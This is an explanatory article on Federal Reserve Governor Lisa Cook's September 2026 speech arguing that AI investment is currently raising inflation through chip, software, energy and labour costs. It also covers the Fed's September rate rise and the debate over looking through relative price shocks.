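# Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook's September 2026 speech on AI and the economy

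## The speech and the economy in which it was given

On 28 September 2026 Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, spoke in Oakland, California, about how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting the American economy. Her main claim was that AI is currently pushing inflation up. She expected it to lower inflation by making workers more productive, but only modestly and not for some years. She saw little sign so far that AI was disrupting jobs on a large scale. Twelve days earlier she had voted with the rest of the Fed's rate-setting committee to raise interest rates for the first time in three years.

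According to the notice *Fed Governor Cook to Give Update on AI and the Economy* (2026), the speech was the opening keynote of Oakland Tech Week and was cohosted by the Kapor Center, an Oakland organisation that works to open the technology industry to more people. The Fed published the text as *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (2026).

Cook is an economist who had studied innovation, including patents, for about two decades when she joined the Board of Governors, the seven-member body in Washington that heads the Fed, in 2022. In *The opportunities and risks AI presents for the economy and financial system*, which she delivered at Stanford in May 2026, she recalled adding machine learning to the American Economic Association's summer programme in 2018, when she was its director, and using machine learning in her own research before she joined the Fed.

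Fed governors give their own views in speeches. In a footnote to a February 2026 speech, Cook wrote that her views were "my own and not necessarily those of my colleagues" on the committee that sets interest rates (Federal Reserve, 2026). The wording is standard, but committee members do differ on AI. Irwin (2026) notes in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has said AI's productivity gains would let the economy grow faster without inflation. Cook shares that hope but doubts the timing. She has one of the committee's twelve votes, and investors read a governor's speech mainly for clues to how the governor will vote.

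Cook called the speech an update because she had spoken about AI at least five times before, in Toronto (22 September 2023), Atlanta (1 October 2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summer institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts (17 July 2025), Washington (24 February 2026) and Stanford (27 May 2026). The Toronto speech was the first in which a top Fed official discussed AI and the wider economy in detail, according to Axios' *Top Fed official sees "cautious optimism" in economic impact of AI* (2023).

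### Her argument in outline

1. Companies are spending so heavily on AI that the prices of chips, computers and software have surged. Cook puts part of this down to a shift in spending that should ease as supply catches up, Irwin reports. She thinks the Fed should not try to fight it, because its tools are "too blunt to target narrow sectors".
2. The pressure is spreading. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, take construction workers and energy that other businesses also need. Companies have spent only a fraction of the $2 trillion they have announced, so more is coming, as Once (2026) reports in *Rate outlook darkens as AI and oil compound Fed's challenge*.
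3. AI has also lifted share prices, and this encourages consumers to spend more. Eastmoney's *美联储库克：AI虽有望带来生产率提升 但短期难遏通胀* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the speech, lists this among her reasons to expect broader price pressure.
4. In time AI will let people produce more in each hour of work, and that should bring "modest disinflation within the next few years". She does not expect it soon enough to offset the pressure building in late 2026.
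5. There is limited evidence so far that AI is disrupting the labour market widely. In the medium term, though, she sees a risk of "a painful transition" for workers.
6. Inflation was high enough to call for September's rate rise, and the labour market is strong enough to bear higher rates. What the Fed does next depends on the data.

Beyond all this she is hopeful: in the long run, she told the Oakland audience, AI can raise living standards for all Americans.

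Cook forecasts that price rises will spread from the AI sector to the rest of the economy and that productivity gains will come late, and her case depends on both. If the price rises stay in the AI sector and fade as chip makers catch up, then by her own reasoning the Fed has little to respond to. If the productivity gains come early, they could cancel much of the pressure that worries her. She gave no firm date for them, and according to Eastmoney she conceded that any estimate of when and how fast they will affect inflation is uncertain and needs more study.

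### The Fed's goals and its main tool

Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which officials call the dual mandate. Congress did not define stable prices, so the Fed chose a target of 2% inflation a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The Commerce Department publishes this index every month, and it tracks the prices of the goods and services people consume, from petrol to legal advice. "PCE inflation" is the index's rise over twelve months. Economists also watch a "core" version that excludes food and energy, whose prices can swing enough to hide the trend.

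Cook said that AI will eventually bring modest disinflation, which means that prices will rise somewhat more slowly, not that they will fall. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and prices rise 3.4% over the next year and 2% the year after. The basket costs $103.40 after one year and about $105.47 after two. It still gets more expensive in the second year, even though the inflation rate has fallen.

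She expects it because of labour productivity, or output per hour worked. A firm whose staff produce more in an hour can pay them more without raising prices, because the labour in each unit of output costs no more than before. If this happens across the economy, incomes can grow faster without raising inflation, or grow at the same pace while inflation falls.

Productivity is mostly outside the Fed's control, but the Fed does control a short-term interest rate. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional Fed presidents, who take turns voting. The Fed keeps the market rate inside the range mainly by paying interest on banks' deposits at the Fed, since no bank will lend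 to another for much less than it can earn there.

Few people outside banking borrow at the federal funds rate, but as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Fed raises rates to 3.75% to 4.00% as inflation remains elevated*, it influences what households and businesses pay on mortgages, credit cards and business loans. When the FOMC raises the rate, those loans tend to become more expensive. Some families put off buying a house or a car, and some firms shelve an expansion. Sellers then face fewer buyers and have less room to raise prices. The drawback is that they also have less reason to hire. These effects build up over many months.

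The federal funds rate affects spending in general. Raising it does not increase the supply of chips or oil, and the FOMC cannot set one rate for data centres and another for house buyers. This is what Cook meant by calling the Fed's tools blunt. To bring down chip prices by raising rates, the Fed would have to slow the whole economy.

The Fed's two goals conflict when inflation is high and unemployment is rising, because any change in the interest rate helps with one problem and worsens the other. The Fed did not face that conflict in September 2026, when inflation was too high but jobs were plentiful. Cook's finding that AI has so far done little damage to employment therefore matters for interest rates too, because mass lay-offs would have made raising them much harder to justify.

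### Inflation, growth and jobs in autumn 2026

PCE inflation was 3.4% in August 2026, and core inflation was 3.0%. PCE inflation had been above the Fed's 2% goal for more than five and a half years, as Saphir (2026) notes in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*. Prices rose 0.3% in August, after rising 0.1% in July, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Inflation cooled slightly last month even as consumers stepped up spending*. A rise of 0.3% every month would add up to about 3.7% over a year.

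The August figures came out on 30 September, two days after the speech, so Cook had to use estimates. The estimates turned out too high, as did those Warsh had given reporters twelve days before the speech.

| Figure for the year to August 2026 | Total PCE inflation | Core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Warsh's estimate, 16 September | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Cook's estimate, 28 September, as Once reports it | 3.8% | 3.4% |
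| Commerce Department, 30 September, as Rugaber reports it | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Most of the gap probably comes from a change in method rather than a sudden cooling of inflation between the speech and the release. When the Commerce Department released the August figures, it also changed how it measures several prices, including those of investment management, legal services, and computer software and accessories. The change cut July's inflation rate from 3.7% to 3.4%. If it lowered August's rate by the same amount, the old method would have given about 3.7%, which is what economists had forecast. The revision is relevant to Cook's subject because software is one of the products whose prices she linked to AI.

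The choice of index matters even more. On 16 September, Warsh (2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*) put core inflation at 3.2% on the PCE index and 2.4% on the better-known consumer price index, which covers a somewhat different set of purchases and weights them differently. The Fed's problem looks a good deal smaller on the consumer price index, but its goal refers to the PCE index.

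AI was one of several causes of the inflation, but it cannot have been the first, because inflation rose in early 2021, five and a half years before the speech and well before the rush to build data centres for AI. Inflation also did not stay high throughout. In a July 2026 speech on the economic outlook, published on the Federal Reserve's website, Cook recalled that it had fallen from 2.8% in April 2024 to 2.3% in April 2025, close to the goal. Then the government changed its policy on tariffs, the taxes on imported goods. A higher tariff normally raises the price of an import once. This lifts the yearly inflation rate for about twelve months, until the prices from a year earlier also include the tariff.

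A Fed official told the FOMC in September that geopolitical tensions had escalated over the late summer of 2026 and pushed up energy prices, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Saphir mentions the conflict in the Middle East as a further threat to supply chains. In a speech that August, Cook had named tariffs, the Middle East war and investment in AI as drivers of inflation. She thought at the time that all three might ease, which would remove the case for raising rates, according to The Standard's *Feds Cook ready to raise rates if inflation doesnt start easing*.

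Energy cannot account for all of the excess, because inflation excluding food and energy was still a full percentage point above 2% in August. Expensive fuel does also raise core prices, for instance through air fares and delivery costs. Dividing the remainder between tariffs, AI and everything else is much harder, because the price index measures prices and not their causes. Cook was careful to say only that AI "appears to be" adding to inflation.

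The rest of the economy was doing well. Unemployment stood at 4.1% in August. Warsh told reporters that job openings and weekly hours were increasing and that claims for unemployment benefit were consistent with full employment. Growth had beaten expectations. In her July speech, Cook recalled that forecasts made in 2025 had put growth at 1.4% for that year and 1.6% for 2026. By mid-September 2026, Fed policymakers' median forecast for 2026 was 2.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). They expected PCE inflation to fall from 3.7% in 2026 to 2.3% in 2027. Cook said AI was postponing this return towards 2%.

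Pay was rising more slowly than prices, Rugaber reports, and in September a widely followed index of consumer confidence fell to its lowest level since 2014, below its pandemic low. Later data showed that inflation rose again in September and that third-quarter growth beat expectations (Revell, 2026, *Fed's preferred inflation gauge rose in September as third-quarter GDP beats expectations*).

### The rate rise of September 2026

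On 16 September the FOMC raised the federal funds rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, the first increase since July 2023. All twelve members voted for it (Federal Reserve, 2026). The committee said that inflation remained elevated and that the move would support "a timelier return" to 2%. It also described productivity growth as strong and capital investment as robust. Cook discussed both in her speech, describing investment as a source of current inflation and productivity growth as a later remedy.

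Warsh explained the reasoning. In August, at the Fed's yearly symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he had said the committee could leave rates alone only if it was confident that underlying inflation was moving to 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed". In September the members decided that inflation had not met that test. Warsh said prices in too many categories of goods and services were still rising by more than 3%, whether measured over the past six months or the past twelve.

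Inflation helps to explain why he described the move as removing "a dose of accommodation", meaning that borrowing had been cheap. Before the rise, the range was 3.5% to 3.75% and Warsh's estimate of inflation was 3.6%, so a bank that borrowed at the federal funds rate paid roughly nothing after inflation. After the rise, and with inflation at the published 3.4%, it paid about half a percentage point, which would still slow the economy only mildly, if at all.

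Warsh also cited the risk that inflation could keep itself going, according to Xinhua. If the public stops expecting inflation to return to normal, workers ask for larger raises and firms set higher prices in advance, which can sustain inflation. Expectations had not shifted in this way by September. According to the minutes, both market prices and surveys put longer-term expectations at levels consistent with 2%. The committee was acting to keep them there.

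Cook's vote was a change from the position she had held only weeks earlier. At the July meeting she and most other members had preferred to wait for more data, and in August she still said it had been right to hold rates while she watched how inflation developed. She had hoped that tariffs, the war and AI investment would all put less pressure on prices. By the time she spoke in Oakland, energy prices had risen and she had concluded that AI's pressure on prices was broadening.

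## Rising prices for chips, computers and software

### Relative prices and inflation

A relative price change is a change in one good's price compared with the prices of others. If laptop prices go up by a fifth while rent, bread and haircuts cost the same as before, the relative price of laptops has risen. Inflation is a general rise in prices. The two are easy to confuse because a price index is an average, so one large increase can raise it even when other prices stay the same. The Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* gives the example of petrol, where trouble in the oil market can lift the overall inflation rate even if most other prices hardly move.

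The effect of a price increase on measured inflation depends on the good's share of consumer spending. In a hypothetical example, a group of goods makes up 2% of spending, and its prices rise 20% in a year while all other prices rise 2%. The group contributes 0.4 percentage points (0.02 × 20) and everything else contributes 1.96 (0.98 × 2), so measured inflation is 2.36%.

The following year depends on what the group's prices do next, if all other prices again rise 2%:

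| The group's prices in the second year | Inflation in the second year |
|---|---|
| Rise another 20% | 2.42% |
| Stay at the new level | 1.95% |
| Fall back to where they started | 1.56% |

If the prices stay at their new level, the group adds nothing to inflation in the second year. Shoppers still pay a fifth more for these goods, so they may not feel any improvement, but the inflation rate is back to about 2%. A small group of goods can hold inflation up only if its prices keep rising.

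### Cook's case for leaving chip prices alone

In Oakland, Cook applied this reasoning to the part of the surge in technology prices that she attributed to a shift in spending towards AI. She said that using interest rates to fight that part "could be a mistake" and, Irwin reports, that "addressing relative price shifts is not our role."

Cook had made part of this argument in Anchorage on 5 August. In *Outlook for the U.S. and Alaskan Economies* (Cook, 2026), she attributed some of the recent pressure on goods prices to a "relative demand shift from the AI buildout". She expected some of that pressure to fade as supply chains adjusted and the industry became more efficient.

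Cook's argument covers only some of the surge in technology prices. She treated the rising cost of power and builders as a separate and more worrying matter. Her argument rests on three claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others: that spending has shifted, that supply will catch up, and that higher interest rates would do more harm than good.

### What happened to prices in 2026

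Memory chips, which hold the data a processor is working on, have had some of the steepest price increases. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory. The Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, cites a Bank of America estimate that memory makes up 35% to 40% of what cloud companies spend on data centres, chips and other lasting assets for AI, two to three times the historical level. Memory that goes into data centres is not available to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles, who also need it.

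The newspaper's example is a 32-gigabyte memory kit on Amazon, which went from about $110 to $415 in a year. Few households buy memory by itself, so this is an extreme case, but official statistics also show prices rising. According to Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, a broker's commentary on the figures for June 2026, manufacturers of computer storage devices were charging 32% more than a year earlier, a record. Much of the increase came in two jumps, of 8.8% in January and 8.7% in June. The total for the half-year was 23%, so prices rose only about 4% altogether from February to May, and by May the worst might reasonably have seemed over.

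Consumers are paying more too. Computers normally get cheaper each year, partly because statisticians count a faster machine at the same price as a price cut. Counterpoint Research's *US Inflation Numbers Show Impact of Memory Shortage on PC Prices* notes that computer prices in the consumer price index (CPI) were rising year on year for only the second time in 15 years, after an earlier rise at the height of the pandemic. Consumer prices for software and accessories rose 17% in the year to June, also a record, after falling for much of the previous decade. Apple also raised prices, which Charles Schwab took as evidence that the AI boom had begun to affect shoppers.

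Prices showed no sign by October of the easing that Cook expected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that rate for the three months to October, or almost 6% in a single quarter, though three-month rates are more volatile than yearly ones. Smartphone prices had a record increase. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) explains that overall consumer prices have no twelve-month rate for October because the 2025 government shutdown left no figure for that month to compare with.

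### How much this adds to inflation

These are large increases in things that take up little of most people's budgets. In December 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave computers, peripherals and smart home devices a weight of 0.262% in the CPI, and software and accessories a weight of 0.027%.

According to the Star-Telegram, software and accessories make up about 1% of the PCE index, compared with less than 0.5% in other developed economies. Their PCE weight is about 37 times their weight in the CPI. A 17% rise in software prices would therefore add about 0.17 of a percentage point to PCE inflation and about 0.005 of a point to CPI inflation.

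This helps explain the 0.8-point gap between Warsh's two figures for core inflation. *US Inflation Measures Tell Two Different Stories*, from the bond investment firm PIMCO, found that different weights were driving much of the gap, and that the main categories involved were technology, tariffs and some services. By the rough calculation above, software would account for about a fifth of Warsh's gap.

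Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a note published by the Fed, calculated that software's contribution to core inflation between November 2025 and March 2026 was more than nine standard deviations above the historical mean. The figure is so high partly because software used to contribute very little. Core inflation has averaged about 2.2% since 2000, with hardly any of it coming from software, according to the Federal Reserve's data for the note. Software and accessories made up 5% of the goods in the core index but caused 60% of those goods' inflation over six months, according to *Computer Software And Accessories Impact On Core PCE Inflation* (2026) by the fund manager GSFM.

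Both calculations date from May, before the Commerce Department changed its measure of software prices in September, so software's contribution may look smaller in the current data.

Even on the older figures, technology prices explain only part of the excess inflation. Without the 0.17 of a percentage point from software, August's core inflation rate would still have been above 2.8%, compared with the actual 3.0%. Excluding computers and phones would lower it a little more. So even if the Fed accepted everything Cook said about chips and software, it would still have most of the excess inflation to deal with.

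### Whether spending has shifted or grown

In a pure shift, people and companies spend more on one thing and less on others. Prices rise where demand has gone up and soften where it has gone down, and the average does not have to change much. GSFM gives the example of a household whose income does not keep up with technology prices. It may have to choose between gadgets and eating out, which would make it harder for restaurants to raise prices.

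Some of the figures Cook gave in Anchorage are consistent with a shift of resources towards business investment, much of it in AI, and away from house building. In the first half of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 10% and consumer spending at close to 2%, while investment in housing fell by about 3%.

But total spending was growing too. Output rose at a 1.8% pace over the same months, and unemployment was low. Companies were borrowing to build data centres, and borrowed money can add to other spending instead of replacing it. Other prices did not soften either, and Warsh complained in September that too many categories were rising by more than 3%. Tariffs and oil contributed to those increases, so this evidence does not prove that AI has raised demand across the whole economy, but it does make "shift" an incomplete description of what AI spending has done.

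PIMCO's *Supply Shocks and AI-Related Demand Blur Inflation Signals for the Fed* leaves open whether the boost to demand from investment will outweigh the squeeze of higher prices on most households' real incomes.

### Whether supply will catch up

High prices give chip makers a strong incentive to produce more, but a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. In the short run, they can do little except increase output at existing plants and choose which customers to supply.

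Demand has kept growing. In May and July, Cook put companies' announced data centre plans at more than $1.5 trillion. By late September her figure was $2 trillion, most of it still unspent. In *Economic outlook*, her July speech in Washington, Cook (2026) said the AI buildout showed no signs of slowing and that spending on robotics could come next. If companies carry out even half of these plans, chip makers will still be trying to catch up with rising demand.

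Goldman Sachs, cited by the Star-Telegram, expected the pressure on prices to peak before the end of 2026, after price rises in the affected category had reached perhaps 30% a year in November. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, expected AI to keep adding to inflation for another 12 to 24 months, according to Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026). These forecasts could both be right, because price rises that peak in December and then slow gradually can still add to inflation for a year or more.

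Chip prices only have to stop rising for the inflation to end, as in the middle row of the table; they don't have to fall. This helps Cook's case, because stopping the rise requires much less new capacity than a return to 2025 prices would.

Software fits her account less well, because copying a program doesn't require a factory. GSFM blames the price rises on scarce computing power, while the Star-Telegram points to AI that companies are building into their products. More chips should eventually help bring prices down if software firms are passing on the cost of running AI, but probably not if they are charging more because customers will pay for the new features. Where those features make a program more useful, part of the increase is payment for a better product. A price index should leave that part out, though statisticians find the adjustment difficult.

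### What higher interest rates would do

Cook's strongest point is her doubt that interest rates could curb these price increases. Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor, told Marketplace that companies were so excited about AI that he was not sure rates half a percentage point higher would slow their investment. A company that expects AI to transform its business, and fears that a rival will get there first, will probably invest whether interest rates are 4% or 4.5%.

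Other borrowers are more sensitive, and they would suffer most of the harm. If the central bank in the illustration above insisted on 2% inflation in the first year, while the small group's prices were rising 20%, all other prices could rise by only about 1.63%. To slow those price increases, it would have to weaken demand for housing, cars, restaurant meals and everything else, none of which had caused the problem. Those prices often respond slowly to weaker demand, and when they do, people lose work before inflation comes down.

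Raising interest rates may sometimes be worth the harm it does, even though rates can't target chip prices specifically. They can't target rents or medical bills either, and the Fed still raises them when prices are rising across the economy.

### The case for looking through

Central bankers "look through" a price shock when they leave interest rates unchanged because they expect the shock to pass by itself. A tariff, a failed harvest or a closed shipping route can raise a price once and lift the yearly inflation rate for only about twelve months. Higher interest rates work slowly, so much of their effect would come when inflation was already fading, and they would hurt the economy needlessly.

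Advisor Perspectives' *The Bernanke Consensus on Oil Shocks is Truer Than Ever* (2025) calls this the orthodox view and says it depends mainly on people's inflation expectations being low and "anchored". Anchored expectations stay near the target whatever the latest figures, so a price shock does not set off the self-sustaining inflation that Warsh warned of in September. PIMCO notes that simple rules for setting interest rates would imply increases even when a supply shock has caused the inflation, but that theory and history both favour caution about tightening aggressively.

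*Relative Price Shocks and Inflation* (Wolman, 2026), a Richmond Fed paper that mentions AI's demand for electronic components, concludes that a relative price shock affects inflation only temporarily unless monetary policy makes the effect permanent. This supports looking through the shock, since it implies that the inflation will end. But looking through also requires the Fed to keep the rest of the economy on a path consistent with 2% inflation. If it keeps interest rates too low for too long while it waits for chip prices to settle, other prices can keep rising after chip prices have settled.

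### When the shocks keep coming

The usual advice assumes that shocks come one at a time, with quiet periods in between, but the United States has had few quiet periods lately. In November 2025, Cook argued in *The economic outlook and monetary policy* that tariffs should in theory raise prices only once. She estimated that core inflation would have been about 2.3% without them, and she thought it was on its way back to target. By July 2026, most of the price increases from tariffs seemed to be over, but inflation had still risen because energy and AI were now pushing prices up.

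Each of those shocks may have been temporary, and looking through each may have been sensible at the time, but households and firms still experienced more than five years of inflation above 2%. In July Cook warned that firms' decisions on prices and wages may depend more on past inflation than on its causes. A shop owner whose costs have risen every year since 2021 has little reason to care whether the latest increase was a "relative price shift". In May Cook had said that firms could build even short-lived shocks into their prices, and that workers could bring them into wage negotiations.

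A shock to one industry can also affect inflation for longer than simple arithmetic suggests, even if expectations don't change. In *Relative price shocks and inflation dynamics*, Afrouzi and Bhattarai (2026) model an economy in which one sector makes inputs for another and the two change their prices at different speeds. For example, chip makers might change prices every month, while firms that use chips do so once a year. When chips become harder to produce, chip prices jump at once, but the other firms raise theirs gradually, as each reaches its annual price change. In the model, this delay produces persistent economy-wide inflation even when the central bank keeps output at its sustainable level. To end that inflation sooner, the central bank would have to push output below that level.

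The shock in the model is a fall in productivity, whereas the chip shortage comes from a surge in demand. The difference hardly matters to a laptop maker, since its parts cost more either way. The model undermines the hope that the effect will be gone within a year, but it does not imply that the inflation is permanent. In the model, the central bank still faces the same unpleasant choice between lost output and slower disinflation.

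So far, inflation has not begun to feed on itself, which is the most feared outcome. In July Cook described medium- and long-run inflation expectations as mostly anchored, and most measures of wage growth were slowing to rates consistent with 2% inflation. This is good evidence against a wage-price spiral but weaker evidence that the Fed can safely wait. As Cook pointed out, expectations may be anchored because people trust the Fed to act. Ken Kuttner, a former Fed economist, told Marketplace that the Fed's decision would be much easier if inflation were not already so far above target.

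### What Cook added on 1 October

Three days after the Oakland speech, Cook appeared with New York Fed president John Williams at an event at his bank. She told him the AI buildout was "potentially creating inflationary pressures that may not resolve very quickly", and that this was one of her main concerns for 2027. She said supply shocks had become more frequent and their effects had been surprisingly persistent, and she worried about where the next bottlenecks would appear.

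She also said the Fed's conventional view "used to be" that it should look through such shocks, because higher rates could not bring down oil prices or stop a war but could cost jobs and output. She now thought the "optimal response" might be different, Saphir reports, depending for instance on which sectors the shocks affected.

Her two statements are consistent, but the second makes the first less reassuring. In Oakland she argued against using interest rates to counter price rises that stay within the AI sector, and she was more concerned about those that spread. A long shortage gives price rises more time to spread. Her comment about sectors fits with this, because chips go into cars, medical equipment and the computers of nearly every office, so a shortage of them can affect many more prices than a shortage of coffee. She can believe that the Fed should not try to bring down the price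 of memory but may have to respond if expensive memory raises other prices.

The Oakland argument that interest rates can't produce chips holds however long the shortage lasts, since rates will be no better at it in 2028 than in 2026. But the expectation that supply will catch up is less useful to the Fed the longer that takes. If Daco's upper estimate of 24 months is right and the Fed simply waits, inflation could stay above target for more than seven years in a row. That would strain the public's trust that inflation will return to 2% much more than a single bad year would.

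## How data centre spending raises other prices

Cook's bigger worry is that AI will raise prices far outside the technology industry. It could do so through competition for electricity, water and building workers, and through extra spending by people whose shares have gained value. She warned that even if inflation in the AI sector eases, "new and more broadly based price pressures may take its place", Once reports.

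At Stanford in May, Cook had described AI as a smaller cause of inflation. She said petrol was the main reason inflation had risen, and called AI investment "yet another shock to prices" that could add to the others. She already saw its effects in the prices of chips and software, in utility bills and in the wages of specialist building trades. But she expected inflation to start falling again without a rate rise.

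| Cook's figures | Stanford, 27 May | Oakland, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Investment that companies have announced | More than $1.5 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Rise in electricity prices over a year | About 5% | About 5% |
| Rise in water prices over a year | About 5% | About 5% |
| Estimated PCE inflation | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Estimated core PCE inflation | 3.3% | 3.4% |

Announced investment grew by a third between May and September, though the two totals may not cover quite the same things. Cook's May figure covered data centre plans, while Once describes the September figure as AI investment plans. In both speeches, Cook described electricity and water prices as rising at about the same pace, which is consistent with steady pressure on utility bills but isn't evidence that the pressure was growing.

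Once also reports that core goods prices were rising at an annual pace of more than 3% in 2026. This is weak evidence of spreading inflation, because those goods include computers and software, and software alone had caused most of the increase in GSFM's earlier calculation. Tariffs had also raised the prices of many other goods. A better test would be whether prices outside technology and imports had started rising faster.

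### From a data centre to an electricity bill

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a town. When a company builds one, the local utility has to find that power and carry it to the site, and both can affect other customers' bills.

In much of the United States, power plants sell electricity in wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. If demand grows faster than supply, expensive plants have to run more often. Every utility that buys in that market then pays more, including those that serve no data centres, and most eventually pass the cost on to their customers.

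The utility may also need new lines, substations or power plants. It recovers the cost from its customers over decades, at rates that state regulators approve. In a hypothetical example, a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour must cover 10 cents of fixed costs. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and all customers pay the same charge per kilowatt-hour.

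| Extra fixed costs a year | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Yearly charge for a home using 10,000 kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.2 cents | $917 |
| $200 million | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| $400 million | 11.7 cents | $1,167 |

A data centre that mostly uses existing grid capacity can lower its neighbours' electricity bills, because it shares costs that they would have paid anyway. One that needs a lot of new equipment raises their bills, unless regulators make it pay the difference. The first data centres in an area can use the grid's spare capacity, which leaves less for later ones. This supports Cook's argument, since companies have carried out only a fraction of their plans and the expensive connections may still be to come.

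The 5% rise so far is harder to tie to AI. Cook attributed at least part of it to AI infrastructure, according to Once, but utilities have other reasons to charge more. Many are replacing old equipment and protecting their lines against storms and fires, and fuel prices affect the cost of generation.

Prices in general rose 3.4% in the year to August. If electricity prices had risen at the same rate, a household that used to pay $150 a month for electricity would pay $5.10 more. With the 5% rise Cook cited, it pays $7.50 more. The extra $2.40 needs an explanation specific to electricity, and data centres are only one possible cause. They could have added more than $2.40 if something else held prices down, but the national average can't show whether they did.

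The direct effect on inflation is also small. If electricity makes up 2% of consumer spending, a 5% rise in its price adds 0.1 percentage points to PCE inflation, compared with 0.04 points for a 2% rise. Core inflation excludes household electricity bills, so higher electricity prices can raise it only through businesses' costs. A 5% price rise adds 0.1% to the costs of a supermarket that spends 2% of its budget on electricity.

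Households near large clusters of data centres may face much bigger increases than these, and they have good reason to complain to their regulators. But the Fed's target is for inflation across the whole country, which a steep rise in a few counties hardly changes.

Data centres may still contribute to higher power prices, even though prices also rise for other reasons. A utility that is already short of equipment and paying more for fuel will spend more to supply each new customer. The causes can make one another worse, which is one reason it is so difficult to work out how much each adds to prices.

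### Water

The link between AI and water bills is weaker. Many data centres use water for cooling, and a big one can strain a small town's supply. But water systems are mostly local, so a data centre in Virginia doesn't affect water bills in Ohio, though it can raise wholesale power prices in neighbouring states.

Data centres could explain much of a 5% national rise in water prices only if they pushed prices up enormously in the places where they cluster. A more plausible explanation for a nationwide rise is that utilities everywhere have to replace old pipes and treatment plants. Unlike electricity, water counts towards core inflation, but it takes up a small share of most budgets.

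### Building workers

Data centres need large numbers of electricians, pipefitters and cooling engineers. A contractor who can earn more on a data centre has less reason to rewire a house, so the homeowner has to pay more or wait. Higher repair bills are the most direct way this competition affects households. In May Cook said wages in the specialist trades had "picked up notably".

The cost of a new house affects the inflation figures slowly. Official statistics treat a newly built house as an investment, and the PCE index measures housing costs by rents, including an estimate of what owners would pay to rent their own homes. If the high cost of electricians leads a builder to cancel a block of flats, tenants are affected only after the flats would have been finished, when they have fewer homes to choose from. Owners of clinics, shops and warehouses also pay more for building work, and may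 pass the cost on to their customers over many years.

But house building has been weak, which should free workers and materials for data centres. The best evidence for this objection comes from the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), which shows that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, despite the AI boom, because the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have fallen. Alisdair McKay, an adviser at the bank, said one would expect such a great opportunity to raise total investment, but "we have not done that in the aggregate."

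S&P Global found the same pattern within construction. Spending on data centre buildings was almost four times its 2021 level, while spending on other structures had barely changed.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI investment is overheating the whole economy, but weaker evidence against Cook's narrower point about shared resources. Electricians can be scarce while roofers look for work, because a roofer would need years of training to wire a data centre and may not live near one. The rise in specialist wages is consistent with such a shortage.

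House building is also weak partly because of the same competition. The Minneapolis Fed blames high interest rates, but adds that data centres have driven up the cost of construction inputs and may attract money that would otherwise have gone into housing. To the extent that data centres have displaced homes that some families and developers could no longer afford to build, total investment stays flat even though the competition has raised prices.

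The offset may not last. If interest rates fell and house building recovered, builders would compete with data centres for workers and materials, and total investment could jump. Cristina Arellano, another adviser at the bank, said AI "definitely" increases potential price pressures in the short and medium run, though other changes in the economy were offsetting much of the effect of AI investment. The article concludes that AI is heating the economy moderately.

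### The wealth effect

The second route is through the stock market. When a company announces a big investment in AI and investors expect large profits, its shares go up, as do those of the firms that will supply its chips, power and buildings. People with shares in a retirement fund then have more than they planned for, so they save a little less and spend more on restaurants and holidays. If restaurants and hotels are already busy, they can raise their prices, which people who own no shares also pay.

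Economists call this extra spending the wealth effect. Eastmoney's report on Cook's speech gives no figure for its size. Research on earlier periods has typically found that households spend a few cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth.

Suppose that AI has added $5 trillion to the value of American households' shares, and that they spend 3 cents a year of each added dollar. Their extra spending would be $150 billion a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $21 trillion that American consumers spend. At 1 cent it would be $50 billion, and at 5 cents $250 billion. The true range is even wider, because nobody knows how much of the rise in share prices is due to AI.

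Data centre spending raises inflation more when the economy has little slack, meaning unused labour and capacity that businesses can put to work without raising prices. A half-empty restaurant, for example, can serve more diners at the same price. With unemployment at 4.1% in August, the economy did not have much slack, so the extra spending was likely to raise prices more than it would in a recession.

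The Minneapolis Fed also includes spending out of wealth among the forces heating the economy. But overall consumer spending does not appear to be booming. It grew at a pace of only about 2% in the first half of 2026, and consumer confidence was very low in September.

One explanation is that wealthy people were spending more while others cut back. The richest tenth of households own the great majority of shares, and most workers' pay was rising more slowly than prices. The wealth effect could then be real but add little to overall inflation, because it would offset weak spending elsewhere. It would still raise the prices of things shareholders like to buy and keep total spending from slowing, which matters when inflation is already above target.

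The wealth effect can reverse much faster than the competition for electricity. Share prices can fall by a fifth in a few weeks, while a utility that has built a new power line charges for it over decades. If investors lost faith in AI, Cook's two routes could both weaken at once, because shareholders would probably cut their spending and companies might cancel data centres.

Shareholders who spend their gains are doing so before AI has brought the profits that investors expect. If those profits come from greater productivity, the economy will eventually produce more to meet the extra demand. Until then, shareholders are spending more on much the same supply of meals, hotel rooms and haircuts, which pushes up prices.

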